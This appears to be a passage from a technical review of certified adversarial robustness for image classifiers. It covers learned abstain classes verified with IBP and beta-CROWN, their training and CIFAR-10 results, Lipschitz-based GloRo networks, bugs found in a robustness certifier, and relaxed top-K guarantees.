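The extra layer raised the number of failures from 13 to 21. Since the two networks are equivalent, the eight additional failures must come from looser bounds. The abstain classes account for only six of them, which suggests that the other two are points the first network had verified through their ordinary label. An increase is expected because IBP bounds loosen with depth, but its size could be quite different elsewhere, since this is a single small network with one set of weights.

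### Tighter bounds with beta-CROWN

The bounds on the hidden neurons remain loose no matter how well the algorithm chooses the weights. For a final check after training, Baharlouei and colleagues therefore adapted the beta-CROWN verifier to several abstain classes. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses linear bounds, which account for how each neuron depends on the input.

If a ReLU unit's input cannot change sign within the ball, the unit either passes the input through unchanged or outputs 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the verifier bounds its output between two straight lines. If the input v ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the output is at most u·(v − l)/(u − l) and at least α·v, for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier uses the upper line where the unit has a negative coefficient and the lower line where it has a positive one. It works backwards through the layers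 to obtain a linear function of the original input, whose minimum over the ball is easy to compute.

The earlier sections used an invented network with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The correct label leads k by h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5, and the abstain class leads k by 2·h2 − 0.8. The best mixture bound with IBP was 0.05, and the true minimum is 0.2.

With a weight of 0.25 on the abstain class, the average lead is 0.75·h1 − h2 − 0.575. The first neuron is stable, so h1 equals x1 + x2. The second is unstable, with an input between −0.2 and 0.6, so h2 is at most 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.15. After substitution, x1 cancels and the average lead is at least 1.5·x2 − 0.725. The lowest value of x2 is 0.6, so the average lead is at least 0.175.

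To close the remaining gap, the verifier splits the unstable neuron into two branches. In the first, x1 − x2 is at least 0 and h2 equals x1 − x2 exactly. In the second, x1 − x2 is negative and h2 is 0. With a weight of ⅓ on the abstain class, the average lead in the first branch is (4/3)·x2 − 0.6, which is at least 0.2, and the average lead in the second is at least 0.33. The lower bound, 0.2, is the true minimum.

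In larger networks, the bound for a branch may come from points outside the branch. The β in the name stands for a set of multipliers that reduce this problem. In a branch where v is at least 0, the verifier subtracts β·v, with β at least 0, from the function it minimises. Inside the branch this never raises the function, so the bound stays valid. Outside the branch v is negative, so the subtraction raises the function and those points matter less. Wang and colleagues adjust α and β using gradients, and any permitted values give a valid bound, as with the weights η.

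Algorithm 2 of Baharlouei and colleagues adjusts all three sets of numbers in turn. It updates α with an existing software library, then repeatedly updates β by a gradient step and η by the same kind of multiplication as before. For this to work, the verifier has to treat the average of the leads as one quantity. One appendix does this by placing the weighted combination at the output and propagating it backwards. Another appendix writes the bound as a weighted sum of one bound per class. If the verifier minimises each of those bounds separately, the best weighted sum equals the best single bound, so mixing gives no improvement. In the example with a1 and a2, the bound would be −0.8 instead of 0.2.

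Branching also makes it important to choose new weights in each branch. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, y always trails k by 1, and the abstain classes have these leads over k:

- d_1 = 0.5 − 2.5·ReLU(−x)
- d_2 = 0.5 − 2.5·ReLU(x)

a2 leads by 0.5 when x is negative and a1 leads by 0.5 when x is positive, so k never wins. A verifier that keeps the same weights for the whole ball cannot prove this, even with exact minimisation, because the best single set of weights gives a1 and a2 half each, and the average lead then falls to −0.75 at both ends of the range. If the verifier splits at x = 0, it can put all the weight on a2 in the left branch and on a1 in the right, and both bounds are 0.5.

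The method can in principle decide every case if it uses new weights in each branch. Wang and colleagues prove this for a single output by showing that the bounds are exact once the verifier has split every unstable neuron. The same holds for a maximum of several leads, because in a fully split branch the leads are linear functions of the input and the branch is convex, so the minimax theorem applies again.

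The amount of computation grows with the number of branches, which can reach 2^N for N unstable neurons. Wang and colleagues tested their verifier on three CIFAR-10 networks without abstain classes, with a time limit of one hour. They used 100 problems for each network, each involving one image and one wrong label.

| Network | Average time | Average number of branches | Share that ran out of time |
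|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 seconds | 208,018 | 3% |
| Wide | 78 seconds | 116,913 | 2% |
| Deep | 5.7 seconds | 41 | 0% |

The verifier solved more than 90% of the problems within ten seconds, so a few hard cases dominate the averages. Abstain classes add only M weights per branch to the values the verifier adjusts, which is few compared with the α and β values. But the full CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images with nine wrong labels each, which gives up to 90,000 problems. Baharlouei and colleagues think branching takes too much computation for large-scale training, so they train with IBP and use beta-CROWN afterwards. This raised the share of verified images by one to two percentage points on their shallow networks.

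### What a counterexample must do

Another way to check the certificate is to search for a counterexample, which is a point in the ball where some wrong label k beats y and every abstain class. The same k must beat all of them at the same point; beating each at a different point isn't enough. In the example with a1 and a2, k beats a1 only when z is below −0.2 and a2 only when z is above 0.2. No z satisfies both conditions, so there is no counterexample.

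Each abstain class therefore adds a condition the attacker must meet. In a CIFAR-10 network with four abstain classes, the no-wrong-label guarantee can fail in nine ways, one for each wrong label, and each requires five inequalities to hold at the same point.

Existing verifiers can accept this condition without a new algorithm. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the standard format for such problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The user specifies what would count as a counterexample by listing one or more alternatives, each with conditions that must all hold together. The no-wrong-label guarantee fits this format, with one alternative for each wrong label and M + 1 inequalities in each alternative. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the current tool built around beta-CROWN, won the 2025 competition. Its developers had added a technique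 that discards parts of a branch where no counterexample can lie.

An exact verifier does not need the weights η. A common method is mixed-integer programming, which represents each unstable ReLU unit by a variable that can only be 0 or 1. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that includes linear conditions on the outputs. For the no-wrong-label guarantee, those conditions are that k scores higher than each of the M + 1 allowed classes. If the solver proves that no input in the ball meets them, the classifier never predicts k in the ball. These problems are hard because of the 0-or-1 variables, and further abstain classes add inequalities but no more of these variables. Even so, exact solving is limited to fairly small networks or easy inputs.

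A verifier can replace the exact problem with a faster approximation. It usually does this by multiplying each condition by a non-negative multiplier and adding the results. If the weighted sum of the leads is positive throughout the ball, the leads cannot all be negative at any point, so no counterexample exists. When the multipliers are scaled to sum to 1, they are the weights η from Theorem 1.

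Kotha and colleagues go further by using the conditions on the outputs to narrow the ranges of the hidden neurons. In the invented network, h1 is at least 1.4. In a counterexample, a wrong label must score higher than both the abstain class, which requires h2 to be below 0.4, and the correct label, which requires h2 to be above 0.45. No value of h2 meets both conditions, so the proof is complete without any search over weights.

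Adding this method to alpha-beta-CROWN raised the number of verified inputs from 149 to 154 out of 200 on four networks for MNIST digits, and from 48 to 54 out of 116 harder cases on an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons. Kotha and colleagues consider the object-detection task particularly suitable for the method because a counterexample must meet several conditions at once. A counterexample for a network with abstain classes must do so too, although their robustness tests did not include such a network. Computation grows with the square of the network's depth if the verifier narrows the ranges in every layer, so they applied the method only to the last two hidden layers in the object-detection test.

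## Several abstain classes: training, unused classes and results

A certificate for several abstain classes rarely succeeds on a network that wasn't trained for it. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore include the interval-bound certificate in the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which the proof succeeds.

### A loss that every allowed class can lower

Of the loss's three terms, only the robust-or-abstain term differs from the case with one abstain class. At each point in the ball, it now takes the smallest of M + 1 cross-entropy losses, one for the correct label y and one for each of the M abstain classes.

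Training again minimises an upper bound on the highest value that this smallest loss reaches in the ball. Theorem 3 of Baharlouei and colleagues extends the earlier formula to several abstain classes:

log( 1 + Σ over k ≠ y of e^(−b_k) )

where b_k is the bound from Theorem 1. At every point in the ball, at least one allowed class leads the wrong label k by b_k or more.

To prove this bound, let a be the allowed class with the highest logit at an arbitrary point in the ball. Its lead over each wrong label k is at least b_k. If the cross-entropy of a compares it only with the wrong labels, its loss is log(1 + Σ e^(−lead over k)), which is at most the formula above. The smallest loss at this point is no larger than the loss of a, so the formula bounds it too. Since the point was arbitrary, the bound also holds at the worst point in the ball.

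As with one abstain class, the bound can fail for ordinary cross-entropy, and it can fail by more as M grows. If y and ten abstain classes tie far above every wrong label, each has an ordinary cross-entropy of log 11, about 2.40, while the formula gives almost 0. The formula is more sensible for training than ordinary cross-entropy, because a tie between allowed classes does not weaken the certificate.

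The example from the previous section shows how much a second abstain class can lower the loss. It has one hidden value z between −1 and 1, a correct label that always scores 1 below k, and two abstain classes that score z + 0.2 and −z + 0.2 above k. With no abstain class, b_k is −1 and the loss is 1.31. With only the first abstain class, b_k is −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. With both, b_k is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. If the second abstain class were a copy of the first, the loss would stay at 1.17.

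The formula also determines how strongly training acts on each class. The bound b_k is a weighted average of leads at the worst point in the box, so the gradient to an allowed class is proportional to its weight η_m in that average. A class with weight 0.4 gets four times the gradient of a class with weight 0.1, and a class with weight 0 gets none.

### The training schedule

Training has three phases. In the first, λ1 and λ2 are both 0, so the network learns without any reward for abstaining. In the second, all three terms apply and the training radius rises linearly from 0 to its final value. In the third, training continues at that final radius. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the original form of IBP training needed this slow increase in radius to stay stable.

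Each training step has four parts:

1. For every picture in the batch and every wrong label, search for good weights η and record the bound b_k.
2. Compute the ordinary IBP loss, which rewards only the correct label.
3. Compute the robust-or-abstain loss from the bounds b_k.
4. Add the loss on the unperturbed pictures and adjust the network by one gradient step.

On CIFAR-10, Baharlouei and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps of 1,600 images each. The first phase took 5,000 steps and the increase in radius took 50,000. After the first phase, each image needed a search for weights for each of its nine possible wrong labels, which adds up to about 1.4 billion searches over the remaining 95,000 steps. At that scale, a fast approximate search is more useful than an exact one.

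### Copies and idle classes

More abstain classes give the network more ways to avoid a wrong label, but the trained network may not use them. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy and demonstrate it with their one-dimensional classifier, in which genuine inputs cluster around 0 and adversarial inputs around −10 and +10. The good solution has one threshold at −5 and one at 5, and its error rate is about 0.45%.

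Suppose instead that both abstain classes have the logit x, while the genuine class has a constant logit of 5. Both thresholds are then at 5, and the classifier accepts everything below, including the whole cluster at −10. When both thresholds are at the same point t between 0 and 10, the error rate is

1/3 + ( e^(−t) + e^(t−10) − e^(−t−10) ) / 6

The 1/3 comes almost entirely from the cluster at −10. The rest is lowest when t is just under 5. The total is then 33.6%, the same as with one abstain class.

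No small change improves this solution. The classifier accepts an input only if it lies below both thresholds, so lowering either threshold raises the error and raising one of them changes nothing. A large change would help. If the second class's logit flattens from x to 0 and then tilts to −x, the error rate falls to 0.45%. But during the first half of that change the error rate stays at 33.6%, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. (This example uses the error rate itself as the loss. Cross-entropy is smoother and would still push the second class a little, so real training may escape more easily.)

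In a deep network, both kinds of failure can persist because the gradient an abstain class receives depends on its weight. If two abstain classes are identical and the search starts them with equal weights, they end with equal weights, receive the same gradient and remain identical. If an abstain class's logit is too low to help, the class gets almost no weight and therefore almost no gradient, so its logit stays low.

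Baharlouei and colleagues observed degeneracy on CIFAR-10 in shallow networks with one convolutional layer followed by the output layer. Results improved as the number of abstain classes, M, rose from one to four, then gradually got worse as M increased further. With ten abstain classes, the network did worse than with one, and several of the ten caught similar adversarial images.

Lack of capacity cannot explain this, because a network with ten abstain classes can imitate a network with one by keeping nine logits very low. Degeneracy alone explains only why ten classes would be no better than one. They might do worse for two other reasons. In ordinary cross-entropy, ten tied abstain classes count as much as one class with a logit 2.3 higher, so the loss on unperturbed pictures pushes their logits down harder. The search must also set eleven weights instead of two, and if it stops early,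 useless classes may still have some of the weight and loosen the bound.

### A penalty for idle classes

The remedy is a penalty on classes that the certificate hardly uses. Let η̄_m be the average weight of allowed class m over all pictures in a batch and all their wrong labels. The penalty is

μ · Σ over m of max( 0, γ/(M+1) − η̄_m )²

A class adds nothing to the penalty if its average weight is at least γ/(M+1). Below that threshold, its penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. Because the averages depend on the whole batch, Baharlouei and colleagues can no longer run the search on each picture separately, so they run it on groups of at most 64.

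Moving weight to an idle class usually lowers the bound for the current picture, but it gives the class a gradient, so training can make it outscore wrong labels at points where the other abstain classes do not. The certificate remains valid. After training, a verifier can ignore the penalty and use the best weights for each picture.

Baharlouei and colleagues recommend using as many abstain classes as ordinary ones (M = K) and setting γ = 1/(K + M). They found that μ worked best between 0.8 and 1.5. For CIFAR-10, M is 10 and γ is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, whereas equal sharing among the eleven allowed classes would give each a weight of 0.091. Their stated aim is to use all the abstain classes in balance, but with these settings the penalty only discourages average weights below about 0.0045.

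As printed, the penalty looks too weak even for that. If all ten abstain classes were idle, it would be about 0.0003 at most. The search adds this to a sum of up to 576 bounds, one for each combination of 64 pictures and nine wrong labels. In a full group of 64, the penalty's pull on a single weight is at most about 0.00002. The certificate's pull equals the class's lead, which is normally far larger. Since the penalty had a clear effect in the experiments, the code probably scales it differently from the published formula.

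### Choosing the number of abstain classes

Baharlouei and colleagues tried every number of abstain classes, M, from 1 to 20 on the shallow networks. Without the penalty, three abstain classes worked best on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. With the penalty, performance was nearly the same for any M from 4 to 20, and on CIFAR-10 it came very close to the best network without the penalty. The main benefit of the penalty is therefore that it avoids a search for the right M, which would require changing the output layer and retraining for every candidate. The penalty adds two settings, γ and μ, but the same formula for γ worked best on both datasets.

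The experiments on shallow networks also included a network with an extra layer that can merge the abstain classes into one. The added layer has K + M neurons, and the network has K + 1 outputs. In principle this network can do everything the original can, but it did worse after training. Baharlouei and colleagues attribute this to the looser interval bounds of deeper networks.

The extra layer's width may also matter. With M = 10 it has only 20 neurons, far fewer than the layer before it. Mao and colleagues proved for linear networks that boxes become imprecise when a layer reduces the number of dimensions. In their experiments, widening a network improved certified accuracy but deepening it did not. A wider extra layer might have narrowed the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence against merging in general.

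### Results on deep networks

Baharlouei and colleagues used the architecture of the 2021 network with one abstain class for their main comparison on CIFAR-10. Verified error is the share of images without a proof that the output is always the correct label or an abstention.

| Test radius | Abstain classes | Verifier | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | One | IBP | 55.60% | 63.63% |
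| 8/255 | Several | IBP | 56.72% | 61.45% |
| 8/255 | Several | Beta-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% |
| 16/255 | One | IBP | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several | IBP | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| 16/255 | Several | Beta-CROWN | 66.25% | 62.81% |

With IBP as the verifier in both cases, several abstain classes lower verified error by 2.18 percentage points at radius 8/255 and by 3.35 points at 16/255. On 10,000 test images, that is 218 and 335 more certificates, respectively. The number of correct labels falls by 112 at 8/255 and rises by 12 at 16/255.

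Baharlouei and colleagues claim a gain of more than five points on CIFAR-10. Comparing the old network under IBP with the new one under beta-CROWN in the table gives gains of 6.08 and 5.11 points. The tighter verifier accounts for 3.90 points of the first gain and 1.76 of the second. Beta-CROWN would probably also have improved the result of the deep network with one abstain class, but the comparison does not include that figure.

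The gains under IBP are probably too large to be chance. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained certified networks with different random seeds, the standard deviation was at most about half a point. At 8/255, however, the standard error rose, so part of the gain could come from a different balance between the two errors. The results for shallow networks are better evidence that the gain is more than a change of balance. Baharlouei and colleagues varied λ2 from 0 to 100 to trace a trade-off curve, and the networks with several abstain classes had the better curve.

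On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, using several abstain classes makes little difference. It lowers the reported success rate of a PGD attack from 4.15% to 3.91% and raises standard error from 4.74% to 4.97%, which means 24 fewer successful attacks and 23 fewer correct labels on 10,000 digits.

### Refusals that count as successes

At 16/255, the network with several abstain classes has a lower verified error than standard error. This would be impossible if a certificate required the correct label, because the ball includes the unperturbed picture. So a picture must count as verified even if the network abstains on it before any attack.

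The network labels 33.75% of the unperturbed pictures correctly, but beta-CROWN certifies 37.19%. At least 3.44% of the test set, or 344 pictures, therefore have a certificate without a correct label. The certificate rules out a wrong label on the original picture, so the network refuses all 344. The true number of such refusals may be much higher.

The same may be happening at 8/255, where the network labels 43.28% of pictures correctly and beta-CROWN certifies 42.45%. If every certified picture were correctly labelled, the certificates would cover 98% of the correctly labelled pictures, compared with 64% for the plain IBP network in the same comparison. Abstain classes should raise this share because they make the guarantee easier to meet, but it seems more likely that many of the certified pictures are ones on which the network abstains.

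Refusing a picture that the network would otherwise mislabel is a benefit, but it should not count as much as a correct label, and Tramèr's robust risk with detection gives it no credit. By that measure, the error at 16/255 is at least 66.25% for the network with several abstain classes and at least 66.37% for the network with one, whichever verifier one uses. Both figures are only lower limits, so they do not show which network is better on this measure. That comparison would require knowing how many pictures are both correctly labelled and certified for each network.

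The attack results at 8/255 are also a problem. Baharlouei and colleagues report that PGD succeeded on 60.29% of pictures against their network, while the verified error from beta-CROWN is 57.55%. A sound verifier can't certify a picture that has been successfully attacked, so the verified error would have to be at least 60.29% if both figures described the same network and used the same scoring.

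The conflict is more likely to come from a difference in networks than from a difference in scoring, since the standard error reported with the attack figure is 56.44% instead of 56.72%. If the attack figure counted every picture that the network refuses before the attack as a success for the attacker, attack success could never be lower than standard error, but on MNIST it is 3.91% against a standard error of 4.97%. Even if the networks differ, a gap of at least 2.74 points in verified error is large for two similar networks, so the 57.55% is the least reliable number in the comparison. If the true verified error were 60.29% or more, the gain over one abstain class would be at most 3.34 points, even with the tighter verifier.

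### Certified training without abstain classes since 2023

Networks without an abstain option have improved since these experiments. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) reran the main certified training methods in one code base, and Kaulen and colleagues later tuned several of them automatically. MTL-IBP has the lowest verified error in *CTBENCH* at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one measured under a PGD attack and one computed with IBP.

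*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a second network as a teacher. The teacher trains only on attacks, which makes it accurate but almost impossible to certify. The student, called CC-Dist, trains on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds and also learns to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer.

The table gives results at 8/255. Here the certificate requires the correct label throughout the ball.

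| Training method | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, the baseline in the 2023 comparison | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| Plain IBP, tuned automatically in 2026 | 49.02% | 64.65% |
| MTL-IBP, from *CTBENCH* | 45.72% | 64.59% |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 44.82% | 64.95% |

Plain IBP improved by 3.79 points without any abstain class, more than the 2.18 points gained by using several abstain classes instead of one. The later IBP networks have a different architecture with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network during training. They also start from weights chosen to stop the interval bounds from growing too quickly. Kaulen and colleagues found that giving the loss on unperturbed pictures more weight than in earlier studies also helped.

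Under IBP, the network with several abstain classes has a verified error 3.50 points lower than CC-Dist's, but its standard error is 11.90 points higher and its guarantee is weaker. CC-Dist, which is newer and has no abstain classes, looks like the better choice for most uses at this radius.

Progress on the stronger guarantee is slow. On CIFAR-10, the teacher in De Palma's study raised certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% at 2/255 and from 34.89% to 35.05% at 8/255. The gain at 8/255 is well within the variation between training runs. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius and points to Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how quickly the output can change.

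SortNet has the lowest verified error of these, at 59.61%. This is lower than the 61.45% of the network with several abstain classes under IBP, even though SortNet's certificate requires the correct label. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a gain of 1.39 points over the previous best from adding generated images to the training data. If the previous best was SortNet's, verified error fell to about 58.2%.

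None of this rules out a better network with abstain classes. The newer methods could be combined with Theorem 3, which works with any box of hidden values. SABR, one of these methods, finds an adversarial example and then applies IBP only to a small box around it. The robust-or-abstain loss could use the same small box during training, as long as a verifier checks the full ball afterwards.

The larger radius, 16/255, is more promising to try because the gains from abstaining were greatest there. *CTBENCH*, Kaulen and colleagues, and De Palma all tested CIFAR-10 only at 2/255 and 8/255, so their results don't show how well current training without abstain classes would do at 16/255.

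No later work seems to train several abstain classes for a certificate. Recent research on certified detection has taken a different approach. For example, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects an input when a computed test fails.

### Small images, small networks and one norm

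Baharlouei and colleagues tested only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are 28 and 32 pixels wide, and their deepest network has six layers. Researchers have since applied certified training to somewhat larger problems, with poor results. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 pixels wide, De Palma's network labels 28.62% correctly and has certificates for 14.12%, at a radius of only 1/255.

The recommended number of abstain classes would also require a lot of computation on such data. With M = K, every picture requires comparing each of K − 1 wrong labels with K + 1 allowed classes. CIFAR-10 needs 99 comparisons per picture in each round of the search. ImageNet, with 1,000 labels, would need about a million. A smaller M would reduce this, but Baharlouei and colleagues expect that large datasets with many labels may need far more abstain classes than the three or four that worked best here.

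Baharlouei and colleagues tested only the ℓ∞ norm. The method would also work for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, which limit the total change across the image, if the interval calculation started from an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball.

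## Certified radii when abstention is computed: Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

The certificates for learned abstain classes give a yes-or-no answer for a single radius, which the user chooses in advance. Finding how far the guarantee extends around a particular input therefore requires a search. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that bisection would work with a complete verifier, one that always settles the question. Each test halves the range of possible radii.

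IBP's bounds only get looser as the ball grows, so bisection finds the largest radius that IBP can certify, even though IBP is not complete. In the invented network with one abstain class, a search between 0 and 0.4 succeeds at 0.2, fails at 0.3 and converges to 0.25, while the true no-wrong-label radius is 0.35. Ten such tests take little time with IBP, but each one could take minutes with beta-CROWN.

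Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing both use a formula to compute a certified radius for each input. They can also abstain without a learned abstain class, because the same calculation determines when to abstain.

### Bounding how fast a network can change

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. Distances in this section use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, unless stated otherwise. Suppose the correct label's score is at least 0.9 higher than every other label's, and each of these differences has Lipschitz constant 3. Then the correct label keeps the highest score under any input change smaller than 0.3.

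The simplest way to bound L for a whole network is to multiply the largest stretching factors of its layers. This factor is the spectral norm of the weight matrix for a linear layer, and 1 for ReLU, which never moves two numbers further apart. The first layer of the invented network turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), which stretches every vector by √2. The lead of y over k is h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5, which changes by at most √5 per unit change in the hidden neurons. The product is √10, about 3.16. Since y leads k by 0.9 at the input, it stays ahead within a distance of 0.9/3.16, or about 0.285.

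That is the exact radius here, because the first layer stretches all directions equally. In most networks the product overestimates the Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) computed a bound on the order of ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 15.8 for one trained to keep the bound low.

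A large lead by itself is therefore not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues examined an ordinary 56-layer network whose lead of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### The violation logit

Leino and colleagues add one output to the network, which wins when the network cannot certify its own label. They call the result a GloRo network, short for globally robust. Let j be the ordinary class with the highest logit, and let L_i be an upper bound on how fast logit i can change. The added violation logit is:

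z_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ z_i + (L_i + L_j)·ε ]

The formula assumes z_j falls as fast as it can while each rival rises as fast as it can. If z_j is still higher than z_⊥, no rival can exceed it anywhere in the ball. Otherwise, the network abstains.

Take three classes, with cat in the lead:

| Class | Logit | L_i | Shifted logit at ε = 0.4 | Shifted logit at ε = 0.6 | Distance at which it could draw level with cat |
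|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Dog | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.67 |
| Truck | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.50 |

At ε = 0.4 the violation logit is 3.7, so the network outputs cat. At ε = 0.6 it is 4.3, so the network abstains. The certified radius R is the smallest value of (z_j − z_i)/(L_i + L_j), which is 0.5 here. Truck gives this smallest value, even though dog is the runner-up, because truck's logit can change faster.

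A tighter version bounds the change in each lead directly. If the whole vector of logits has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a lead can change by at most √2 per unit of distance, whereas the formula above allows 2, so the radius is 41% larger.

The violation logit is the highest of several shifted logits, so one could also list these as separate abstain outputs, one for each rival. Unlike in the networks of Baharlouei and colleagues, merging them does not weaken the certificate, because a GloRo certificate doesn't pass any intervals through the maximum.

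### Two radii from one margin

The same bounds give both a correct-label radius and a no-wrong-label radius. Suppose the underlying network, without the violation output, gives the original input its correct label y with certified radius R. The GloRo network outputs y only where y leads every other label by enough to cover a further distance ε, so its correct-label radius is R − ε. It outputs a wrong label k only where k leads y by that much. An attacker must move the input at least R to bring k level with y and at least ε more to give k that lead, so the no-wrong-label radius is R + ε.

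In the example, R is 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the output stays cat within 0.1 and is never dog or truck within 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the two radii are 0.3 and 0.7. With ε = 0.6, the network abstains on the original picture, but it still cannot output a wrong label within 1.1. Raising ε shrinks the first radius and enlarges the second by the same amount.

This is a certified version of Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule. They could only estimate the distance to the boundary, but a Lipschitz bound gives a provable lower limit on it. The classifier therefore refuses every input that the rule would refuse given the exact distance, and possibly others.

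The name "globally robust" comes from the fact that, across the whole input space, a band of refusals always separates regions with different labels. The underlying network gives only one label within ε of each accepted input. If two accepted inputs with different labels were 2ε apart or less, their midpoint would be within ε of both, so the network would have to give it two labels.

### Training the network to refuse less

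Leino and colleagues train with ordinary cross-entropy over all the outputs, treating violation as an additional class that is never the correct answer. In the example, cat has a loss of 0.46 when it competes only with dog and truck. Adding the violation logit of 3.7 raises the loss to 0.85. Training can lower the loss by widening cat's lead or by reducing the Lipschitz bounds. By contrast, the robust-or-abstain loss for learned abstain classes does not make the abstain logits compete with the correct class.

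Leino and colleagues tried a second loss, which worked better. One term rewards the correct label in the original network, and the other penalises any difference between the outputs with and without the violation logit. A weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

A certificate needs a bound only near one input, so one objection to this method is that a global Lipschitz constant must hold everywhere, including far from any real image. Leino and colleagues prove, however, that if local bounds certify a finite set of points for some classifier, another classifier exists that gives those points the same labels and certifies them all with its global constant. The proof constructs a function that grows steadily with distance from the boundary. They acknowledge that it does not show that training will find such a function.

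Their 2021 results compare four methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Here, verified error is the fraction of images whose predicted label is wrong or not certified.

| Method | Error without certification | Verified error | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2018 | 39.9% | 49.1% | 2,516 seconds |
| BCP, which uses local Lipschitz bounds | 34.3% | 48.7% | 5.8 seconds |
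| GloRo | 23.0% | 41.6% | 0.4 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing | 25.9% | 35.8% | 36,846 seconds |

The GloRo network had the lowest verified error of the three methods with a deterministic guarantee and was by far the fastest. Its standard error of 23.0% ignores the violation output. When that output is used, the network labels an original image correctly only if it can also certify the label, so its standard error equals its verified error, 41.6%. The network abstains on 18.6% of the images even though its label would have been correct.

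These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones for 8/255, which used the ℓ∞ norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by c gives an ℓ2 distance of c·√3072, or about 55·c. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.65/255.

### Errors in the certifier itself

The proof assumes that the program computes the Lipschitz bounds correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the original GloRo code sometimes computed them incorrectly. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This barely changes the true Lipschitz constants, but the code computed far smaller ones. It then reported that 98.42% of test digits were correctly labelled and certified at a radius of 1.58.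 They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 digits.

A second bug caused any output with all logits equal to be certified at every radius. Such a tie is the least robust result possible, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs that produce one. Rounding errors caused a third problem in networks with very small weights.

Another weakness is in the GloRo method itself. GloRo networks compute spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with a method that approaches the true value from above. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification, and used exact fractions in it to avoid rounding. Some floating-point issues remain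 outside the certification function.

### Lipschitz networks in 2026

Most recent designs build every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the whole network does too. The review by Brau and colleagues describes three ways to enforce this: adding a penalty to the loss, computing each weight matrix from free parameters by a formula that cannot exceed the limit, and updating the weights only within the set of permitted matrices. The penalty is the least strict, because training may end with weight matrices that are close to the permitted set but not in it.

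Later losses modify GloRo's idea. EMMA adapts the required margin to the runner-up class for each image, so training favors a large radius against that class rather than treating every class equally. BRONet reduces the reward for images whose margin is already large, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other images.

Brau and colleagues report that adding generated images to the training data has raised certified accuracy by up to eight points. In one study of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%, but they doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

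The biggest gap is in certifying transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by other parts, so no single constant limits how fast the output can change. Researchers have built attention layers that do have such a constant, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

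### Guaranteeing a set of labels

A GloRo network abstains on an image of a leopard if jaguar is a close second, even when every other label scores far lower. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) argue that this is often too strict, because confusing similar animals may do little harm and an image of two subjects may have no single correct label.

Their relaxed top-K guarantee allows the network to certify a set of labels. It holds if, for some s no larger than a chosen limit, the s classes with the highest logits remain the same set throughout the ball. The order within the set may change. The network computes a margin for each s as follows:

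1. Take each class in the top s and find its lead over every class outside the top s.
2. Subtract from each lead the most that it could fall within the ball.
3. Keep the smallest result.

The overall margin m is the best of these over all permitted values of s, and the violation logit is the highest ordinary logit minus m.

Suppose leopard has a logit of 4.0, jaguar 3.9 and truck 1.0, and any lead can fall by at most 1 within the ball. For s = 1, the margin is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so an ordinary GloRo network has a violation logit of 4.9 and abstains. For s = 2, jaguar's lead over truck is 2.9, so the margin is 1.9. The violation logit drops to 2.1 and the network accepts. This guarantees that no attack within the ball can bring truck into the top two, though an attack may still change leopard to jaguar.

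Letting s vary is important. Requiring the top two classes to stay the same would not be a relaxation, because a network can score one class far above the rest while the second and third classes are almost tied.

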